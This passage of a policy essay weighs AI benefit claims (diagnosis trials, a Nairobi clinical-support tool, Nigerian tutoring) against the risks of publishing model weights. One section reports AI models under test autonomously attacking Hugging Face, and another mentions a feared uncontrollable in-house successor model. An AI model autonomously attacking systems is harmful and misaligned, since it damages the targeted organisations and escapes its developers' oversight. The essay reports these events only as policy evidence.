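AI diagnosis can also raise the cost of care, depending on the system. EconoTimes reports that a version of MAI-DxO tuned to reduce costs still diagnosed 81% of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. But *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. These results are compatible, since developers can probably build a system that keeps costs down if they aim to. A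 clinic that installs an ordinary chatbot may get recommendations for many scans, and in much of the world many clinics have no scanner.

### When members of the public do the asking

The Gatekeeper answers from a complete case file, while a sick person at home has no file and may not know which symptoms matter.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this makes. Oxford researchers led the study, with co-authors from Britain's National Health Service, the consortium MLCommons and two AI companies, and Nature Medicine published it in February. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five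 courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors had decided which conditions counted as relevant.

The study randomly assigned people to four groups. Three used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

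When the researchers entered the full scenarios directly into the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means it named one in under half of cases. The two groups chose the right action about equally often, but with 600 answers a group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

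GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it was given the whole scenario, but transcripts show that it did so in 65.7% of its conversations with people. At most 34.5% of its users named a relevant condition in their final answers. About half of the loss in accuracy therefore happened before the model gave its suggestions, and half afterwards.

The first problem was mostly missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's opening message left out important details, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The second problem seems to be that users couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right. The users' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7%.

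The models were partly at fault. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in almost the same words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This result may understate how well chatbots would do today. The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully. Companies have since released far stronger models, and a model that asks good follow-up questions might recover much of the missing information. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that it does. Bean and colleagues gave the same models medical licensing exam questions on the same topics, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. They also replaced the human participants with a language model. These simulated users did better than the real ones,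 and their results only weakly matched the human pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about any test, including MAI-DxO's, in which one language model supplies the information to another.

In the University of Oxford's announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, the senior author, compared the tests AI systems need to the clinical trials that new medicines go through. The comparison also helps in choosing a counterfactual. A trial tests a new drug against the best existing treatment, and people who can use a chatbot can usually use a search engine too, so a chatbot should be tested against one.

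In India, families misunderstood Kilkari's recorded advice on breastfeeding, and the recordings had no way of detecting this. A chatbot can answer questions, but in the Oxford trial it was still no better than searching the web.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Professionals can also gain little or nothing from a capable model. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than those without. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

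In February 2024, Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its staff AI Consult, a tool that commented on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to request its comments.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which runs in the background of the electronic record. When the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow rings a small bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Penda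 spent a long time adjusting the thresholds, because staff stop reading alerts that appear too often, and it told the model not to ask for tests that its clinics don't offer.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. They were clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya and have three years of training and a supervised year rather than a medical degree. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

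To measure the quality of care, 108 doctors from around the world rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report for the period after the first month.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
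|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These gains are large for a piece of software. Random assignment and blind ratings make them much more credible than a before-and-after comparison would, and the results for diagnosis and treatment held up when Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between individual clinicians and clinics. The table also shows that, even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits.

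Ratings based on notes can rise when clinicians improve their notes but not their care. A tool that opens a red window when vital signs are missing will produce fuller records, so part of the gain in history-taking may be better note-taking. Better notes don't explain the drop in wrong medicines as easily. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, because random disagreement blurs the difference between two groups.

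Korom and colleagues project that using the tool across Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000. These figures are probably too high because, judging by the rate of visits during the study, the 400,000 covers all visits to Penda, including people who came only to buy medicine or have a laboratory test. The study excluded these and similar visits, which made up about a third of the total. Without them, the figures would be nearer 14,000 and 18,000.

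When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant. Even if all of the roughly 15,000 patients who answered are counted together, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 percentage points worse to 1.1 points better. More than 60% of patients never answered. Staff reports of harm or near misses included no case in which the tool's advice had actively hurt anyone.

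This doesn't mean that the tool failed. Around 96% of patients felt better within eight days with or without it, so there was little room for improvement on that measure. If the half-point gap is real, a study would need about 24,000 answers in each group to detect it reliably. Some benefits wouldn't show up in a phone call, such as fewer unnecessary antibiotics or a case of anaemia caught a year earlier. There is good evidence from Nairobi that the tool improved clinicians' work, but it is still unclear whether it improved patients' health.

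In the first month at Penda, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower among clinicians with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda's staff found that these clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. The company then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached individuals, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Engineers also rewrote the code because replies had become too slow. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. Health ministries thinking of copying Penda may not get the same result, because most national health services would struggle to manage 15 clinics this closely, let alone thousands. Mobile health programmes have lost much of their effect when expanded in this way.

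Penda was also unusually well run to begin with. It had kept electronic records since 2017, and in 2019 it added simple decision trees, without AI, that reminded staff what the national guidelines recommend for common conditions. After this and other improvements, adherence to the guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Clinics still at 40% might gain more from the reminders than from a language model, at least at first.

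OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. These ties could have biased the study towards flattering numbers, but it leads with the smaller of two estimates of the drop in treatment errors. The doctors' ratings showed a 13% drop, while ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a drop of 19% to 22%.

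### After-school tutoring in Benin City

The best-known trial in schools comes from the World Bank's education department. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school English programme at public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. The researchers randomly assigned first-year senior secondary pupils to the programme, where they worked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4, for six weeks.

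Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. However, the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, and six weeks of using a chatbot should improve pupils' knowledge of AI. On English alone, the main outcome, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports an effect of 0.23, which would move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Either effect would be very good for such a short programme. Both measure how pupils performed, so they are better evidence of what people gain than a model's exam score.

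The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that the pupils had gained the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. If this figure was converted from 0.31 standard deviations, it assumes that pupils gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a normal school year. The figure therefore depends as much on how little pupils learn in a normal year as on what the chatbot taught them. At the same rate, the English result converts to 1.1 to 1.5 years, but a pupil who gains that much on one test hasn't covered the syllabus for those years.

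Teachers guided the chatbot sessions, according to ICTworks, a site on technology in development. They opened each one with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked, and closed with a short discussion. The effect therefore comes from extra English lessons, a teacher's attention and a chatbot combined. Isolating the chatbot's contribution would require a comparison group that spent the same afternoons with the same teachers but no AI. A state government would need that comparison to choose between chatbots and additional ordinary tutoring, but not to choose between this programme and nothing.

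Unlike Peru's laptops, the Nigerian programme came with structure and guidance, so there is good reason to expect more from it than from a chatbot that a ministry simply makes available. A test at the end of six weeks can't show whether the pupils will still be ahead in a year.

### From the laboratory to patients

The claimed benefits of AI in science are the largest and would reach the most people, because a new drug can help patients who will never use a chatbot. Those benefits also take the longest to follow from the work.

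AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already changed programming, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that they may change science next. They might propose hypotheses, design experiments and discover algorithms better than any that people have designed.

More ideas are useful only if somebody can check them. According to the same article, which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. This forecast comes from people who build these systems, but they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

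In a hypothetical laboratory, staff think of ten good ideas a month and can test eight, so the backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 20 and takes over enough paperwork for the staff to test ten, the backlog grows by ten a month. The laboratory then produces 100% more ideas but 25% more results, and only the results can help patients. The gain would be larger if AI also helped the staff choose the most promising ideas, which it may well do.

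Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind is more optimistic. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), he writes about using AI on "root node" problems and describes breakthroughs in biology, materials science and mathematics. Unlike a correct mathematical proof, which is a finished product, a finding in biology still has to go through the laboratory and then the clinic.

Rentosertib is an AI-aided drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein to target and then helped design a molecule that blocks it. In 2025 Nature Medicine published a randomised trial of the drug in 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20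 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and each of its four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so it can't establish how well the drug works.

AI deserves only part of the credit for that change, because chemists made and tested the molecules and doctors ran the trial. A single case can't show how much longer people would have taken to find the drug without the software.

### What the promises rest on

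The leaders of AI companies usually describe the benefits in terms of people helped, but cite evidence of what the systems can do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called MAI-DxO "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*). The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), presented the result against a background of growing demand for healthcare and unsustainable costs. Both claims rested on the simulated cases. Suleyman's is easy to defend as a statement about capability, because the system outscored the doctors, but the suggestion that it will relieve health systems needs evidence from a health system.

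Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* makes a softer claim, that the company has the potential to create AI that can "help millions of people when it matters most". This is a hope that depends on conditions, including rigorous science, and it would be wrong to count it as either a failed forecast or a benefit.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. His argument was about future systems, so no trial of present ones could confirm it. One weak point, which Amodei discussed himself, is that faster thinking helps less when experiments and trials are the slow part.

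Funders of health programmes in Africa have somewhat better evidence. OpenAI paid for the Penda study in Nairobi, whose projection of tens of thousands of prevented errors rests on the measured quality of clinicians' work. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Their target counts clinics rather than patients. The Penda results make it reasonable to expect that clinicians there will make fewer mistakes if somebody also pays for the coaching, but they don't yet support a figure for lives saved.

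The funders could test the programme's benefits by starting it in some clinics before others. This would create a comparison group at almost no cost, as Rwanda's staggered rollout of drones did, and 1,000 clinics would see enough patients to measure outcomes that could not be measured in 15. Hospital admissions and deaths among children under five would be better measures than whether people feel better after eight days.

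Microsoft also plans to test MAI-DxO outside simulation. At Beth Israel Deaconess, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. After the Oxford results, it is right to test next how the system handles real people's descriptions of their symptoms. But the design that EconoTimes describes compares diagnostic opinions, so a system could do very well without any patient recovering sooner. Microsoft hasn't said when the study will start.

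## Does the benefit depend on the release?

The tool that checked clinicians' notes in Nairobi ran on GPT-4o, and the pupils in Benin City used Microsoft Copilot. Both are hosted services, where the model stays on the company's computers and users send it text over the internet. Any benefit from these services came without anyone publishing a model's weights. A company that cites clinics and classrooms like these as the reason to publish its weights has to show that publishing would bring them some further benefit.

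This is the premise of dependence, which can fail even for a benefit that is real, large and well measured.

### The same baseline for good and harm

The marginal benefit of a release, like its marginal risk, depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines for risk, including the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Any of them could also serve for benefits. A new model that gives sound medical advice may help millions of people compared with 2023, but may be only slightly better than the model the same company was selling last month. For a decision about a release, the right baseline is whatever will happen if the company doesn't go ahead, including people using rival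 products or a more cautious version of the same model.

Measuring benefits and harms against different baselines can reverse a decision. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year through better health advice and cause 100 through misuse if nothing like it existed. But a rival's model with strong safeguards is already on sale. Without the new release, patients would use the rival's model, which would prevent 950 of the 1,000 deaths. Its safeguards stop much of the misuse, so only 40 of the 100 misuse deaths would still occur. The release therefore prevents 50 more deaths a year but causes 60 more. A company that compared the full 1,000 with the extra 60 would wrongly see an overwhelming case for release.

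Existing policies leave room for counting benefits that do not depend on the release. Under Meta's safety framework, as Williams and colleagues describe it, a model crosses the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Below that threshold, Meta also considers the benefits when it decides how to release the model. Williams and colleagues mention no similar requirement that the benefits depend on the model.

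Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, come close to the same mismatch. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They give a good list of the benefits of openness, then propose to weigh openness against its marginal risks. They rightly add that the benefits can't settle whether any specific model should be open, but it would be more useful to ask how much of each benefit a specific release adds.

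### Selling deliveries without selling aircraft

Zipline's deliveries saved lives in Rwanda's hospitals without the company selling its aircraft to anyone who asked. If it had, the hospitals would have received the same blood at the same speed, but armed groups could also have bought the aircraft. The hospital studies support permitting and funding the flights, but not selling the aircraft openly.

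Open sale would have had some benefits of its own. Another operator might have undercut Zipline. Ghana lost three centres because it was behind on a company's bill, which could not have happened to a ministry with its own aircraft and crews. These benefits are smaller and much less certain, and they are the ones to compare with the harm from armed groups buying the aircraft.

AI companies can also sell a service without releasing the technology behind it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Customers submit their own code, Mythos 5 scans it, and they get back a list of flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack because they can't send it instructions. Some risk remains, since a list of flaws in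 widely used software would also be useful to an attacker. But the arrangement provides much of the protection while the company keeps control of the model.

### What each kind of release adds

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), evaluates other ways to reach the aims of open-source release. There are many options between keeping a model in-house and publishing everything. A company can give access only to users it has vetted. It can offer the model to the public on its own servers, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the model.

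*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of published weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. People get broader access, more freedom to customise the model, and the ability to adapt and run it locally. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. Most claims for open weights rely on the gains in access, customisation and local use, but several of the claimed benefits need less than full publication:

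| Benefit | Smallest release that can deliver it | What published weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap health advice or tutoring | Public access with safeguards | Competition on price |
| Finding flaws in widely used software | Selected users | Help for defenders whom no company has vetted |
| Support for small languages | Public access, if the company supports the language or lets users adapt the model | Adaptation without the company's cooperation |
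| Keeping patient records on site | A private copy for selected users | The same without a contract |
| Use without internet | A licensed local copy | A copy for anyone with suitable hardware |
| Independent tests of behaviour | Public access | A fixed version that the company can't change |
| Research on a model's inner workings | A private copy for selected researchers | Access for researchers whom no company chose |
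| Access that nobody can cut off | Published weights | The whole benefit |

Cost is a weaker reason for open weights than it seems. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If a clinic sent 3,000 tokens of notes per visit and got 500 back, each visit would cost about one cent, or under six cents if the model wrote ten times as much. A clinic with an internet connection can afford that more easily than a server and someone to maintain it.

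The case for release is stronger where clinics lack a reliable connection or rules forbid sending records abroad. These clinics need a local copy of the model, but it doesn't have to be published. A company could license its weights to a health ministry, though the copy might leak, and few companies would bother for a small, poor country. In practice, clinics there will often have no model unless one is published.

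But the model has to run on the clinic's computer. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and skill. A district hospital faces the same obstacle. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, makes this point to health ministries and advises them to invest first in their own workforce and its local knowledge. Publishing a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability) therefore helps offline clinics less than supporters of publication suggest, unless developers use it to build smaller models.

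Researchers have a stronger case for release. Anyone can test a hosted model for errors and biases, but some work on how models function inside requires the weights. Much of that work can use models that are already public, so the added benefit of publishing another depends on whether its inner workings differ enough to teach researchers something new.

Nobody has measured most of the added benefit or harm of releasing a model's weights. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and inferred the models' likely value from related fields. They cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Neither figure measures what one more open model would add. *Open Technical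 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models pose beyond that of closed ones.

### A benefit that did need open weights

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing them. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which comprised more than 17,000 actions according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this required submitting large volumes of real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual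 days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left its systems.

Hosted models were available in this case, but they failed. A vetting programme for security teams might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had already joined, because a company under attack can't wait for approval. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident.

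The case is good evidence for having a strong open-weight model, but weaker evidence for publishing the next one. GLM-5.2 is already out and nobody can recall it, so the benefit of releasing a stronger open model is limited to the defensive work that GLM-5.2 can't do.

### Who got access in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first users, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more across more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. According to SiliconANGLE's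 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also have access.

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching flaws. While that lasts, letting more people search adds less protection than the first 10,000 finds would suggest. Anthropic also estimated in the announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so groups were at most about one in a thousand of them.

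On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocks some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the gaps between their scores come from tasks where the safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so a scientist doing similar work gains very little from the restricted version. Protein designers and security teams may lose much more under the safeguards, and they can apply for fuller access through separate Anthropic programmes.

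OpenAI took a similar route with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. It limited full use of the model's hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI didn't name the companies. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The general model still reached customers, starting with a rollout to selected customers in early September (eNCA, 2026, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Paying subscribers and developers could use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 17 November.

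These companies reserved a narrow set of abilities for selected users while selling most of the model's usefulness to the public. Anyone claiming that the restriction denied patients or pupils the benefits of AI would need to show that those people needed the reserved abilities.

### When a rival's model is already out

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one company's model do little to protect the world if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In that case, OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards, provided that it had rigorously confirmed the situation, judged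 that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause and also committed the company to press the US government for action.

Williams and colleagues find the idea intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, although companies struggle to assess even their own. It would have to judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. It would also have to show that total risk wouldn't rise. For misuse, this would be true only if criminals knew that the rival's model could help them, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Accidents are simpler, because harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people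 who receive it, whichever company's model gives it.

They also worry that if every company reasons this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all, and many small increases in risk could add up unnoticed.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. A second model does patients almost no good, however many people use it, if patients know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from having both. A company that says criminals could use the rival's model also implies that patients could use it.

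Sometimes there's a good reason to treat the two groups differently. A health ministry that has spent a year connecting one company's model to its patient records can't easily switch to another, whereas a hacker may be able to switch in an afternoon. The harm is then more likely than the good to happen without the release, which favours releasing the model. If a rival model is well guarded, patients can switch to it but criminals can't, which counts against the release. A company should say which of these situations it believes applies and why.

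Marginal reasoning can also mislead when several companies use it separately. If five similar models are on the market, removing any one of them would change little, so each has a marginal benefit and a marginal risk near zero, even though the five together may have large benefits and risks. One company deciding about one model should still use the marginal figures, but a regulator setting rules for all five should count the total benefits and harms. The regulator should not add up the companies' own claims, because if each company takes credit for all the good of AI health advice, the regulator would count the same patients five times.

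### The price of holding back

Restricting access tends to exclude poor users first. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its June partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access by the number of people at risk is sensible, but it puts small lenders in poor countries last. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on financial services for the poor, found it unclear whether the protection would extend to microfinance institutions, mobile money operators and community banks. Even Capitec, a South African bank, had to ask for early access, according to TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access.

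Institutions can gain some protection without having access to the model themselves. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, every bank that installs the update gets the fix free. Small institutions also share suppliers. In July 2024 a ransomware attack on one technology provider disrupted payments at nearly 300 small banks in rural India. Giving that provider a strong model, or its results, could protect all of those banks at once. Publishing the weights would give the model to attackers as well as banks, and a bank with no security staff would probably benefit less than the attackers. So I think unequal access is a good argument for quickly widening vetted programmes, with places reserved for suppliers that serve the poor, and a weaker argument for publication.

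Poor countries have a different and better argument for publishing weights, because they could lose access to a hosted service. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. A hospital abroad that relied on such a model would have had no say in this. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that steady availability and political access matter more to the region than which great power has the strongest model. Published weights provide that security, but a slightly weaker open model, kept as a backup, provides most of it. This too is therefore an argument for having good open models, not for publishing each new frontier model.

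Delaying a release can also lead to more deaths than the system would have prevented during the delay itself. Suppose a medical AI system will eventually prevent 3,000 deaths a year, and its use will grow steadily for five years before reaching that level. It would prevent only about 33 deaths in its first four months. But if the company releases it four months late, every later stage of growth also comes four months late, and the delay eventually leads to 1,000 more deaths, the number the system would prevent in four months at full use.

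The 3,000 has to count only deaths that the new model would prevent and existing tools would not. If the previous model stays on sale and would prevent 2,700 of those deaths, the delay leads to about 100 more deaths. The number may be lower still if clinics can use the wait to set up electronic records and train their staff with the older model, which were the slow steps in Nairobi. The company has to weigh these deaths against whatever the delay achieves. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the head start it gave defenders was useful only if they used it to patch.

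Supporters of openness also argue that nobody can list all the uses of a technology in advance. They're right, so a company that counts only the benefits it can name will count too few. M-Pesa's designers, for example, planned a loan service, but customers turned it into a way to send money. Hugging Face hadn't foreseen its own need for an open model either.

But misuse is also hard to foresee, and an appeal to unknown benefits supports every release equally. M-Pesa's customers found their new use within a service run by a phone company. This suggests that discovery needs many users who are free to experiment, which public access to a hosted model already allows, except for uses that require altering the model. A company that hosts a model today can still publish its weights next year, but it can't reverse publication. Waiting usually just delays the unforeseen benefits, while unforeseen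 harm from published weights may be permanent.

The remaining argument is that the public needs to see what AI can do. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, warns that a company could use an AI system in-house to build a stronger, uncontrollable successor. Delaying public release does not prevent this, and it concentrates power in the company and widens the gap between what the company has and what voters, officials and outside researchers know about. The post therefore recommends against delay unless the company also slows development and its own use of the system. It acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release could speed up rivals' AI research, which it considers perhaps the biggest drawback.

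This benefit does depend on release, because a couple of hundred vetted organisations can't give a whole society a sense of what is coming. According to the post, limited access misses most of the good. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, so 15 weeks passed before the public could try a model of its class. But people learn what a model can do by using it, and they can learn nearly all of that from a hosted version with safeguards. For this purpose, publishing the weights would mostly help researchers who want to study the model's internals.

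## How to weigh a benefit claim against a risk

A benefit can be real, reach the people it was meant for and depend on the release, and still be smaller than the harm. The premise of weight is about that comparison. The most direct way to test it is to express both sides in the same unit, such as deaths a year, and subtract:

*Net benefit = (claimed benefit × chance that the effect is real × share of the claimed size that survives testing × share that depends on the release) − (added probability of harm × size of the harm)*

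In an invented example, a company says that publishing the weights of a medical AI model will save 10,000 lives a year. Similar projects work 70% of the time, so the expected benefit falls to 7,000. The ones that work deliver 40% of what their makers promised, which leaves 2,800. Patients could get 70% of that benefit from existing models or a hosted version, so only 840 of the lives saved depend on publishing. Security experts think that publishing raises the annual chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year. Publishing would therefore be expected to cause 160 more deaths a year than it prevents.

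If the experts halve their estimate to 0.05%, the expected harm drops to 500 deaths and publishing comes out 340 lives ahead. It's hard to imagine evidence that could tell those two probabilities apart. The other estimates matter too, as changing them one at a time shows:

| Change to the example | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 1,000 | −160 |
| Chance that the effect is real: 90%, not 70% | 1,080 | 1,000 | +80 |
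| Share of the size that survives: 50%, not 40% | 1,050 | 1,000 | +50 |
| Share that depends on the release: 10%, not 30% | 280 | 1,000 | −720 |
| Added probability of harm: 0.05%, not 0.1% | 840 | 500 | +340 |
| Added probability of harm: 1%, not 0.1% | 840 | 10,000 | −9,160 |

The benefit and risk are too close for this calculation to settle the case, but it does show that better evidence about the risk would help most. Even without any discounts, the benefit could not exceed the 10,000 lives claimed, whereas the risk estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

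Records of similar projects, as in the reference-class method, can help estimate the chance that a claimed benefit is real and, if it is, what share of its claimed size to expect. The share should come only from projects that worked, because the first estimate already accounts for failures. It must also allow for limited reach. A share of 40% is generous for some claims, since Rwanda's hospital records support only about 4% of the saved lives implied by the claim that Zipline had halved maternal deaths.

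The risk estimate needs the same kind of adjustment. Suppose a critic puts the added chance of an attack at 1% a year. There may be only a 50% chance that the model gives attackers any real help. If it does, tests may find only 40% of the help the critic feared, and attackers may be able to get half of that from a rival's model. Together, these three discounts cut the 1% to 0.1%. Without them, the critic would overstate the risk tenfold, and the company's 10,000 overstates its benefit twelvefold.

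Some of the risk can be measured before release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models, defines an "uplift study" as an experiment that compares people who have the new AI with a control group that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The same method can measure benefit, for example by testing a medical chatbot against a search engine.

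### What the sum leaves out

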